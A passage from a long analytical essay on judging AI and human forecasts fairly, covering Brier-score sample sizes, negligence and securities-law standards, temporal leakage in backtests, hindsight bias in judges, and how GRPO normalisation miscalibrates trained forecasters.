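Suppose the evidence supports 60% on every question, and events happen at that rate. One forecaster correctly says 60% each time and another says 70%. After a Yes, the 70% forecaster has the better Brier score by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). After a No, the 60% forecaster is ahead by 0.13 (0.36 against 0.49). The correct forecaster's average lead is therefore

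0.4 × 0.13 − 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.01 per question.

The lead on a single question swings by 0.20 depending on the outcome, so its standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.098. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.098/√n. For the expected lead of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, n has to be 384, or about 400. (The logarithmic score needs about 370.)

Even then, the correct forecaster has only about an even chance of a lead that large, because luck is as likely to shrink the lead as to widen it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 770 questions. The 70% forecaster gets the better score about 13% of the time with 100 questions and about 38% of the time with ten.

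The same calculation for any pair of forecasts gives n = 16q(1 − q)/(p − q)², where q is the correct probability and p is the wrong one.

| Correct probability | Wrong forecast | Questions for a gap of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 1,536 |
| 60% | 70% | 384 |
| 50% | 90% | 25 |
| 40% | 5% | 31 |
| 5% | 1% | 475 |

Large errors show up quickly, but the smaller differences between good forecasters take many more questions to detect. If the professionals' true lead over the bots is as small as the one Wilson reports for summer 2026, Metaculus would need about 600 times as many questions to establish it.

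A company that relied on one bad forecast has only one outcome to go on, which is little help in deciding whether the bot was at fault. The company needs some way to judge the forecast by the evidence available at the time, even though that is difficult.

### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues propose a two-step test for an AI system's statements. Evaluators first decide whether a statement was unacceptably likely to be false, using all the evidence they have, including any that emerged after the system made it. They then decide, without using the later evidence, whether the statement was negligent, meaning that AI systems of the time could have recognised the problem. A statement that was reasonable given the information available when the system made it generally wasn't negligent.

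The information that counts includes anything the system could easily have looked up. If the developer should have given the system access to a source but didn't, the developer may be responsible as if the system had known what the source contained. The negligence test is therefore a version of the diligence standard in which the developer bears part of the duty.

Evaluators would compare the system with other systems, not with its own capabilities, since a company could otherwise escape blame by releasing a weak one. In one example, a sales bot claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type. The claim was negligent if nearly all similar bots would have been more truthful. Alternatively, the evaluators and a set of benchmark AI systems could each give the statement an accuracy score from 0 to 1. The statement is negligent if both scores fall below a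 threshold. If the evaluators score a claim at 0.1 but the benchmark systems score it at 0.8, the claim passes because other AI systems of the time would have made the same mistake.

As an exception, a probabilistic forecast isn't negligent if it lies between the benchmark systems' probability and the evaluators', because it is then closer than the benchmark to the evaluators' figure. For example, suppose the benchmark systems, using the evidence of June 2026, gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, and evaluators who later saw the laboratories' internal records concluded that the chance had been 60%. A system that said 30% wasn't negligent, because it was 30 points from the evaluators' figure and the benchmark was 55 points away. The exception doesn't cover a system that said 2%, which is outside the range from 5% to 60%.

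Neither does a system that said 70%, although its forecast was the best of the three and off by only 10 points. It might still pass the rest of the test, but a better exception would cover any forecast closer to the evaluators' probability than the benchmark was.

A more serious difficulty is deciding what probability evaluators should assign once they know the outcome. If they use all later evidence, they know that AI solved the problem, so their probability is 100% and the 30% forecast is protected. Had no AI solved it, their probability would have been 0%, and the same forecast would have lost its protection because it was on the wrong side of 5%. The test would then depend on luck again. Evaluators could avoid this by using later evidence about how likely the event had been, such as the laboratories' records, while ignoring whether it happened. Evans and colleagues do something like this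 in their example, where evaluators check a weather forecast for a particular day next year against the area's typical weather.

Evans and colleagues also suggest removing a penalty, where feasible, if the statement turns out to be true. That makes sense for a factual claim that the evaluators had wrongly rejected. For a forecast, it would mean forgiving a system that was certain for no good reason, because its prediction happened to come true. Baron and Hershey's participants made the same mistake of judging by the outcome. If a system promises to do something and then doesn't, Evans and colleagues would probably call the promise negligent unless something unexpected had made it much harder to keep.

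A system also passes the test if it makes the same mistake as every other system. If all the benchmark systems gave a probability of 5%, a system that gave 5% would not count as negligent, however poor their shared reasoning was. Evans and colleagues recognise that systems with similar incentives may make similar false statements. Evaluators could build their own system for comparison, but this would be expensive in many fields.

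A broader objection is that a standard of this kind measures credibility rather than truth. Evaluators can compare a statement only with their own best judgement of the truth, so a system passes by saying what they will find believable. Evans and colleagues partly concede this by defining their target as "suspected" falsehoods, though they usually drop the word. When a forecast resolves, the outcome gives evaluators an independent check on what happened. But no outcome reveals whether 5% was the right probability in June, so evaluators have only their own judgement on that question, and the objection applies fully.

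### Forecasts and opinions in securities law

American courts have for decades had to distinguish honest forecasts that turned out wrong from dishonest ones, because investors sue when a company's predictions fail. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, such as profit forecasts by listed companies. In a private lawsuit, a company is generally protected if either it labelled the statement as a forecast and added meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or the investors can't prove that the people responsible knew the statement was false or misleading. The Act doesn't require companies to update a forecast when new evidence arrives, and it doesn't cover some statements, including those in a company's first public offering.

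A test of actual knowledge is much more lenient than a negligence test. A company that carelessly predicts 20% growth is not liable unless someone can prove it knew the prediction was false. Congress wanted companies to keep publishing forecasts, which they might stop doing if every wrong forecast led to a lawsuit. Evans and colleagues think high standards would be less of a burden for AI, since systems could plausibly meet them more consistently than people can. A test of actual knowledge would also be hard to apply to a language model, because it is often unclear what, if anything, the model believes.

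The Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare* offers a better model. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts with drug companies were legal. The US government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. For example, a company that says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without ever having consulted a lawyer might mislead investors, who would expect it to have a proper basis for that belief.

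The reasoning in *Omnicare* applies well to chatbots, though the case isn't a precedent for them because it concerned an opinion about the present, in a document with its own strict liability rules. A user who reads "I estimate a 70% chance" will probably assume that the system looked for recent news. If it didn't, the answer is misleading even if 70% is a good estimate. An evaluator can check whether the system looked by reading a log of its searches, without deciding what the right probability was or waiting for the outcome.

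### What the 5% was a forecast of

A grader needs to know exactly what question was asked before calling the 5% a miss. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a panel of experts and superforecasters for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel project, gives 2%, 40% and 80%, respectively.

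Mayland's forecast is as low as 2% almost entirely because of how the question defines "solved". A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, says so, and its rules require at least two years to pass after publication. A proof from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028. The forecast will therefore probably receive a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, even though AI solved a Millennium problem well before the deadline.

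If the 5% was a forecast on a question with the same rule, it was too high, not too low. Other questions have different criteria. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to operate independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, and its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of that before 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) calls a personal estimate of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off". But Todd was on FRI's panel, and if the 7% was an answer to the panel's question, it will score very well.

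Suppose, though, that the 5% was for AI finding a solution in 2026, as Alexander's wording suggests. In that case the forecast missed, and judging it by the evidence of the time depends on what people could have known that summer. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in about 25 years, which suggests roughly 4% a year for anyone, human or machine. Mayland thinks even that is too high, since the problems had been around for about a century on average. In June, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) covered new results that seemed to "challenge AI's promise" on fluid equations. FRI's panel gave a median forecast of about 20% for 2030, which meant a proof by the end of 2028 because of the two-year rule. Spread over three years, that is about 7% a year.

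There was also evidence for a higher figure. By Todd's account, AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had already reached 40% at the end of 2025 and was 94% by September 2026. Mayland was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the beginning of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Later press reports suggested the problem was Navier–Stokes. Mayland was surprised that the rest of the panel hadn't given Hassabis's statement more weight, and thought some of them might never have seen it.

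On this evidence, 5% looks low but defensible. A forecaster who missed the Hassabis statement does worse under the diligence standard, since the statement was public and directly relevant. But hindsight affects this judgement too, because heads of AI companies make many bold predictions, and this one stands out partly because it was nearly right: another company solved the problem a few months later. A fair grader would check how often similar predictions had come true by June 2026.

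### One miss and a run of misses

How much a single miss shows depends on what else might explain it. Suppose a grader thinks beforehand that there is a 10% chance that the forecasters badly misread the evidence, which really supported 40%, and a 90% chance that 5% was correct. The event was eight times as probable if they had misread the evidence. Once it happens, the grader should raise the chance of a misreading from 10% to

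(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 47%.

That is a good reason to investigate, but not enough to conclude that the forecaster was at fault. If the forecast had been 0.1% instead of 5%, the same calculation would give 98%. One miss can therefore be nearly conclusive evidence against a forecaster who called something practically impossible.

A grader can also find a fault in the reasoning itself, and then the outcome hardly matters. On many AI benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because scores multiply at that stage. Todd admits to having treated it as equivalent to going from 10% to 12%, which would have been a mistake even if AI progress had then stalled and the forecasts had come true.

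Todd's other explanation is closer to bad luck. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the earlier rate. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two, and the faster trend continued. A forecast in the middle can be reasonable when both possibilities are live, even though it is sure to look wrong afterwards. (Todd also admits to giving too little weight to further acceleration, which is harder to excuse.)

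A run of misses is stronger evidence if the questions are independent. If a forecaster correctly gives each of twenty unrelated events a 5% chance, the chance that four or more happen is less than 2%. The misses on AI progress look like such a run. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to reach three hours on one measure of task length by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the figure was $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

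These questions are strongly correlated. If AI improves faster than expected, it will beat forecasts on mathematics, programming and revenue together. When every pair of questions has a correlation of ρ, n questions provide about as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions count as about two. The survey result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a median of 2054 doesn't show how likely the researchers thought 2026 was.

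Misses in successive years are more informative than many misses in one year, although even an unbiased forecaster would err on the low side three years running one time in eight. Whether the forecasters learned should count most. After one year of surprises, they have new evidence that their method underestimates progress, and under the evidence standard they must use it. Todd says that both of the main mistakes were corrected by the end of 2025 and that later forecasts were more accurate. If Alexander is right that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year, those who kept making the same error are at fault, and it becomes harder each time to excuse them on the grounds that nobody could have known.

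Some forecasts missed in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two members of the group behind it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of task that AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from benchmarks, and finds the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. The ratios for the *AI 2027* scenario are above 100.

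Naam's comparison may partly reflect the difference between tidy test problems and messy office work, rather than an error in forecasting either. Still, it makes it hard to claim that forecasters in general underestimate AI. Superforecasters and academic researchers predicted slower progress on the benchmarks than occurred, while the best-known fast scenario predicted progress that was too fast, so their forecasts should be graded separately.

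### The forecaster's dilemma

The Millennium forecast attracted attention because the event was dramatic. Few people go back to a 5% forecast for a breakthrough that didn't happen. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named the resulting problem in their 2017 paper *Forecaster's Dilemma*. If graders look only at the extreme events that occurred, forecasters do best by always predicting disaster, and good forecasters look incompetent.

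Suppose there are 100 possible breakthroughs, each with a true chance of 5%, and five of them happen. One forecaster gave every breakthrough a 5% chance, and another gave every one a 95% chance.

| Questions graded | Honest forecaster's Brier score | Excitable forecaster's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The five breakthroughs that happened | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| All 100 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but this no longer holds when questions are chosen by their outcomes. If a grader counts only questions that resolved Yes, the penalty for a forecast of p is always (1 − p)², so the best report is 100% whatever the forecaster believes. No other scoring rule would fix this, because the selection causes the problem. The same problem arises when a grader scores long-range questions as soon as they resolve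 and most of them can resolve early only as Yes.

Todd notes that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict AI's progress in mathematics, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for that forecast, but to judge whether he is a good forecaster of AI, a grader would also need his failed predictions. To judge Marcus, a grader would also need the predictions he got right.

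Graders can still focus on important events if they choose the questions without looking at the outcomes. They can list possible breakthroughs in advance and score the forecasts for all of them. They can also select questions by forecast, for example by collecting every event that a group of forecasters rated between 3% and 7% and checking whether about one in twenty happened. This would test the 5% forecast much better than the Navier–Stokes proof alone.

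Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scores for forecasts of quantities. The continuous ranked probability score adds up a Brier score for every possible threshold, and a grader who cares about unusually fast progress can count only the high thresholds, such as those above 80% on a benchmark. The score remains proper as long as the grader sets the weights beforehand and applies them to every question, including those where the result turned out to be 30%.

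## Reconstructing what could have been known

A forecasting bot can save every page it reads, and that log is the best record of the evidence it had. But the log won't include evidence the bot should have found and didn't, just as some of FRI's panel may never have seen the Hassabis statement. To apply the diligence standard, a grader has to work out what else was available that day. A backtest, in which a system forecasts past events using only information available before they happened, needs the same reconstruction for every question.

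### Hiding everything after the cut-off

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe a masking procedure that Turtel and colleagues used again in their comparison of scoring rules. One of their questions was whether the Trump administration would announce, before March 1, 2026, that it was suspending or ending its 50% tariffs on Indian goods. The information cut-off was January 15. The procedure has five steps:

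1. Freeze a collection of news articles at the cut-off, using the publishers' dates, and drop any article without a clear date.
2. Write a question from those articles about something that will become known later.
3. Give the forecasting model only articles from January 15 or earlier.
4. Have a separate model read later news and record the outcome, without seeing the forecast.
5. Throw out questions that the second model can't settle confidently.

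The events must also come after the forecasting model's training data ends, since hiding an article doesn't remove what the model has already learned. So the procedure relies on each article's date and the developer's stated training cutoff, either of which can be wrong.

### Pages with the wrong date

Many backtests let the system search the live web with a date limit, but search engines enforce these limits badly. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and allowed only pages from before that month. One result was dated January 14, 2024, but mentioned the prize.

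In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return later information. They limited Google searches for 393 resolved Metaculus questions to pages from before each question opened, and had an AI model check about 100 pages per question. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

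Some of these pages had changed since their publication date. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article contained no later information itself, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. The hardest leak to catch was a CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025. The question was whether there would be a war by 2024, and a forecaster could infer the answer because the timeline didn't include one.

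El Lahib and colleagues then gave the pages to GPT-OSS-120B for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly, so almost all of the apparent benefit of searching came from leakage. The effect on a whole backtest would be smaller, because they had picked questions for which a page revealed the answer. Leakage was also more common for older cut-offs, with about 46% of the pages for 2021 and 2022 containing later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

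A second model can check each search result for leaks before the forecaster sees it. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 questions, scored out of 100. The model GLM-5 scored 45 without search, 56 with a date limit and a content filter, and 72 with the date limit alone. Across four models, dropping the filter added between 12.65 and 16.35 points. In the paper's main benchmark, only 11 points separated the best of 27 model set-ups from the worst, so readers can't learn much from a score unless they know how strictly the tester enforced the cut-off. Leakage doesn't explain all of the gain from dropping the filter, though, because the filter discarded nearly 60% of the results, including some legitimate schedules and speculation.

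Of 10,000 results that passed the filter, 137 (1.37%) still contained facts from after the cut-off. A forecaster gets several results per question, which raises the chance of seeing at least one leak. With eight results and leaks spread at random, about one attempt in ten would include a leak.

The filter shouldn't be given the answer, because it may then throw out legitimate early evidence merely for pointing the right way. Ma and colleagues gave theirs only the cut-off date and each result's title, address, date and excerpt. Even a filter without the answer can make the forecaster look better than it is, as Paleka and colleagues point out. If an article originally made a wrong prediction and its publisher later corrected it, the filter removes the corrected page, and the forecaster never sees the original, which might have misled it.

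The safer approach is to use an archive saved at the time. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, and lets a model read only those from before a chosen date. Search improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested, so it can help without leaks. The size of the improvement is less certain because of how the markets were selected. An AI judge that knew how each market had resolved rated how well the archive supported that result, and Ye and colleagues kept only markets with strong evidence. A forecaster who believed Reddit would probably do better on those markets than on new ones.

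Even correctly dated sources can leak later knowledge through how they were selected. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the Capitol riot in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute. Today's search engine ranks old pages by what has mattered since. People introduce the same bias when they compile evidence. *Frontier Autolab* (2026), which has AI systems run simulated companies through past decades, gives the example of a briefing for 1990 that highlighted a 1989 proposal for linked documents at CERN. The proposal was public by then, but only someone who knew about the World Wide Web would have put it near the top. A plain word-matching search avoids some of this bias but finds less.

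### What the model already knows

Developers publish a training cut-off to tell users when a model's knowledge may be out of date, not to guarantee that its training data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with an official cut-off of October 2023 when Biden had met Xi that year, and its answer identified no meeting. When they told it that its cut-off was November, it correctly answered November 15. This may have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a November visit. A company's instructions to its chatbot can also contain later facts. Claude's instructions reportedly included who had become US president in January 2025, two months after its stated cut-off. A model's release date is a firmer limit, at least for the model itself, but using it leaves fewer questions to test on.

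Some testers instead tell the model to ignore what it knows. Li, Wang and colleagues tried this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. They instructed each model to use only knowledge from before 2023, then compared its scores on questions that resolved before its training ended with its scores on those that resolved afterwards. If the instruction had worked, the scores should have been about the same, but it removed only 48% of the models' advantage on the older questions.

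Those older questions might just have been easier, so Li, Wang and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, had 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have seen, so DeepSeek's lead almost certainly came from memory.

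A grader can't solve the problem by reading the model's reasoning. Reasoning models made no reference to later events in 98.8% of their forecast explanations, but they kept a larger unfair advantage than the other models (0.097 against 0.067 in Brier score).

A more direct test is to ask the model for the outcome without giving it any evidence. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asked a model which way Amazon's capital spending went in the third quarter of 2020, and allowed "unknown" as an answer. The model gave a 97% probability to "up", which was correct. Such high confidence looks like memory, although a good guesser might also favour "up" for a growing company.

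### Questions that give away their answers

Even a model with no knowledge of later events can sometimes infer the answer to a question from its inclusion in a test. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses that question in a backtest that includes only resolved questions. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could have resolved only as No, and a forecaster who knows the year of the test can answer it without any information about her health.

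Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. It affects the early-resolving questions they found, which make up at least 3.8% of one dataset and 10% of another. If a forecaster who would normally score 0.20 gets a perfect 0 on a tenth of the questions, the average improves by 0.02, which is more than the 0.017 gap that once separated superforecasters from the best models on ForecastBench.

Questions written after the event have a subtler bias. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so a writer who works from them produces questions nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. A dataset by Dai and colleagues, for example, asks whether a body would turn up in a trash can on one block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues judge that over 90% of that dataset is too specific in this way. They also found that even weak classifiers could use shortcuts to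 get more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right. Adding altered versions of the questions with the opposite answer helps only partly, because the altered questions are just as odd.

The opposite problem is that some reasonable questions never get written. If a company closes in early 2025, hardly anyone will later write a question about its revenue that autumn, although forecasters in 2024 could well have faced one. A backtest without such questions will make companies look safer than they were.

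Turtel and colleagues reduce these biases by writing questions only from articles published before the cut-off. About 27% of their training questions resolved Yes, which is plausible for questions written without knowing the answers. Their fifth step may still introduce some bias because it is harder to confirm that something didn't happen than that it did, so the questions they discard probably have the answer No more often than the ones they keep.

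### Comparing with forecasters of the time

A grader can avoid much of this reconstruction by looking at what other people predicted on the same day. Market prices are timestamped, and each reflects what traders had found out by then. If a bot gave an event 5% when the market price implied 30%, the bot probably missed something, and it could at least have looked up the price. However, traders may have private information, so a price can reflect more than a diligent outsider could have known.

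Other AI systems allow a closer comparison, because a grader can give them exactly the documents the bot had. If five systems whose training data ends before the event read those documents and give probabilities between 20% and 35%, a forecast of 5% from the bot needs explaining.

Agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence when their forecasts are not independent. People had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons in public. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model could have copied them. If it did, its agreement with the market adds no independent evidence. The earlier formula for correlated questions also applies to forecasters, so ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones.

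Forecasters can all be wrong together. Alexander attributes the 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem to both leading human and AI forecasters, so comparing the two groups would have made 5% look sound. Either the evidence supported about 5% and something unlikely happened, or it supported a higher probability and everyone misread it in the same way. The comparison can't distinguish these cases because it measures what forecasters believed, not what they could have worked out.

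The group's past record can help show whether a forecaster should have departed from the consensus. If events that the same forecasters put at 5% had been happening 20% of the time, and anyone could have checked this, a diligent forecaster should have given a probability well above the consensus. A lone dissenter who turned out to be right is weaker evidence, since a large enough crowd nearly always contains one. Without such a record, the fair verdict is that the forecast was no worse than others made at the time, which may be enough to clear a company of negligence but doesn't make the forecast good.

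### Worlds that can be rerun

The Forecasting Research Institute studies conditional forecasts by replaying games of Freeciv, a strategy game, to see how often an outcome occurs. Nobody can do this with real events, such as AI solving a Millennium Problem in the summer of 2026. The idea predates current AI systems. In 2017 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, proposed scoring forecasts about alternative histories by rerunning a simulated world, and its forecasters read reports of *Civilization* games.

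In the first version, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026), a model read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast its later course. The score depended on one hidden continuation, so luck mattered as much as it does in real life. The November version (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) replays each of eight saved games 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a civilization loses its capital in 600 of the replays, the true probability was about 60%. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and that frequency, so a forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of 60% gets none.

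Showing that 60% was a better forecast than 70% took about 400 questions with real outcomes. With 1,000 replays, one question is enough, because the replays give the true frequency to within about three percentage points.

The 24 models did badly. On questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, the best model's average penalty was 0.103. Forecasting the frequencies from other games would have given a lower penalty of 0.074, although the models hadn't seen those games. For rare events with an average probability of 2%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. When Lee and colleagues revealed a fact about a game's future, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The researchers generally ran the models on their lowest reasoning settings, so the best systems could probably do better.

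These penalties aren't quite a grade under the evidence standard, because the replays start from the complete saved game and the models saw only a report. Suppose two saved games produce identical reports, but one has a hidden fleet beside the capital. The capital falls in 90% of replays with the fleet and 10% of replays without it. If the two games are equally likely, the best possible forecast from the report is 50%, which gets a penalty of 0.16 in both. The replays measure how likely the outcome was given the full state of the game, which may include much that no one could have known.

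Lee and colleagues partly get around this with a disease simulator. They put the report's figures into standard epidemic equations, and the resulting forecasts of infections without a vaccine were better than those of 17 of the 24 models. Those models had failed to use available information, the kind of failure a diligence standard is meant to detect. The simulator can also rerun the same outbreak with and without a vaccination campaign, so a grader can score a forecast of the campaign's effect.

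At least one of the errors, underestimating how large things could get, carries over to real events. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile a quarter of the time, but in Freeciv they did so 56% of the time at 150 turns ahead. In US measles records from 1928 to 1962, they did so 82% of the time at 20 weeks ahead, and all 28 models tested had the same fault.

Model rankings in Freeciv match those on real-world forecasting benchmarks less clearly. They correlate at 0.90 with Metaculus's FutureEval but only 0.37 with ForecastBench. After Lee and colleagues allowed for the models' general ability, neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. Freeciv also has fixed rules and simple computer opponents. Its games are useful for identifying a forecaster's habits, but not for determining the right probability for a real event.

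### Judges who know how it ended

Even if a grader has a perfect file of the evidence from June 2026, someone still has to decide what probability it supported. By now, most potential judges know what happened in September.

The essay *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which Fischhoff and Beyth gave students an account of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Four groups were each told that a different outcome had occurred, and a fifth wasn't told the outcome. All five groups then said what probability they would have given each outcome beforehand. Each of the four groups gave its own outcome a much higher probability than the other groups did. *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff's original paper on the effect, adds that knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant and that the judges were largely unaware of this, so a judge's honest report of having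 ignored the outcome is weak evidence that they did.

Professional experience doesn't remove the problem. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in Rotterdam scored diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10, where 5 or below was insufficient. The cases differed only in the final sentence, which gave the patient's outcome. The average score was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25, just above insufficient, after a bad one.

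No published experiment seems to have had AI judges grade old forecasts both with and without knowing the outcome. The nearest evidence comes from Li, Wang and colleagues, who studied models making forecasts. Telling the models to ignore later knowledge removed 91% of the advantage that knowledge gave them on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because those events get so much coverage. A model that can't set aside an outcome when making a forecast will probably have the same trouble when judging someone else's. AI judges may therefore be least reliable on famous events, which are the ones people most often argue about.

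An AI judge may be very good at applying a definite rule, such as one requiring a bot to search for recent news before answering. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) gave GPT-5 a legal case from an earlier experiment with human judges. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. But the task didn't require GPT-5 to estimate what a pile of articles supported or to disregard a known outcome.

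Worlds that can be rerun, such as games of Freeciv, would allow a proper test for hindsight bias in AI judges. Researchers could show the judges the same report on a game, tell half of them that the capital fell and half that it survived, and ask each how likely the fall was as of turn 60. Any gap between the two groups' answers would be due to hindsight bias.

Until someone runs such a test, the best judge is one that doesn't know the answer, such as a model whose training data ended before the event and which reads only a frozen file. The main drawback is that in a few years this model will be much weaker than the systems it has to judge. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), which concerns AI ratings of investment reasoning before anyone knows the returns, also warns that blind AI judges favour long and confident explanations. It is probably better to ask the judge for its own probability than for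 a mark on the bot's reasoning. A company that expects a dispute can ask several models for their probabilities on the day of the forecast and keep the answers with the bot's log.

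## How the grading rule changes what AI systems say

A mistake in judging one disputed forecast affects only that verdict, but a flawed training score can teach an AI system to keep making the kind of forecast the flaw rewards. Leaderboards can have the same effect more slowly, because developers keep the systems that rank well.

### From scores to updates

Much recent work on training forecasters uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model answers the same question several times. Its answers are partly random, so the probabilities it gives differ. The developer scores each forecast against the known outcome and subtracts the group's average score. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely, including the reasoning that led to them, and makes those that scored below it less likely. The further a score is from the average, the larger the adjustment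 to the model.

Standard GRPO then divides each difference by the standard deviation (spread) of the group's scores. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and a model's eight answers are 60%, 65%, 70%, 70%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 90%. The table shows the update for two of these forecasts under the Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better.

| Forecast and method | Update if Yes | Update if No | Average |
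|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, average subtracted | −0.007 | +0.043 | +0.008 |
| 90%, average subtracted | +0.073 | −0.277 | −0.032 |
| 70%, also divided by spread | −0.16 | +0.33 | −0.01 |
| 90%, also divided by spread | +1.68 | −2.12 | +0.54 |

When only the average score is subtracted, training encourages the honest 70% forecast and discourages the 90% forecast, as it should under a proper rule. When the result is also divided by the spread of the scores, training encourages the 90% and discourages the 70%. All eight forecasts are above 50%, so their scores differ less after a Yes (a spread of 0.044) than after a No (0.131). The division therefore multiplies the 90% forecast's small gain after a Yes by 23, but its large loss after a No by less than 8.

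Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that subtracting the average leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged and shrinks it only slightly, to seven eighths of its size with eight answers. They also show that, when groups are large, the division makes training aim at a distorted probability. This target is each outcome's true probability divided by the spread of scores after that outcome, with the results rescaled to add up to 100%. In the example, the target moves from 70% to about 87%. As the model's forecasts rise towards 87%, the two spreads become even more unequal and the target moves up again.

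Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had already found this runaway effect on yes-or-no questions. They invented 20 kinds of question, each with its own true rate of Yes answers, and used the logarithmic score as the reward. Under standard GRPO, the predictions for every kind ended up at either 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest probabilities available. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained a small language model on real laboratory results to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. In both experiments, accuracy was almost the same with or without the division, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

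Ye, Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern on news questions from Polymarket. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, which searched an archive of dated articles before each forecast. Most of the questions had several options, so they added up the squared errors over all of them, which makes 2 the worst possible score. The model scored 0.731 before training. With the logarithmic score as the reward, it reached 0.687 without the division but 0.779 with it. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771, so standard GRPO had turned a mediocre forecaster into one no better than a uniform guess. (With several options, the division can also make forecasts too cautious or favour the wrong option. In these runs it made them too confident.)

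Developers often also add a penalty for drift, which grows as the model's answers move away from those it gave before training. The forecast that scores best then lies between an accurate forecast and the old one. In a simplified example, if the true chance is 70%, the original model's forecast was 50%, and the penalty is a quarter of the squared distance from 50%, the best forecast to report is 66%. A very light penalty may do little harm, since Bereket and Leskovec used one in the gene experiment and still got well-calibrated models.

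### One model, five rules

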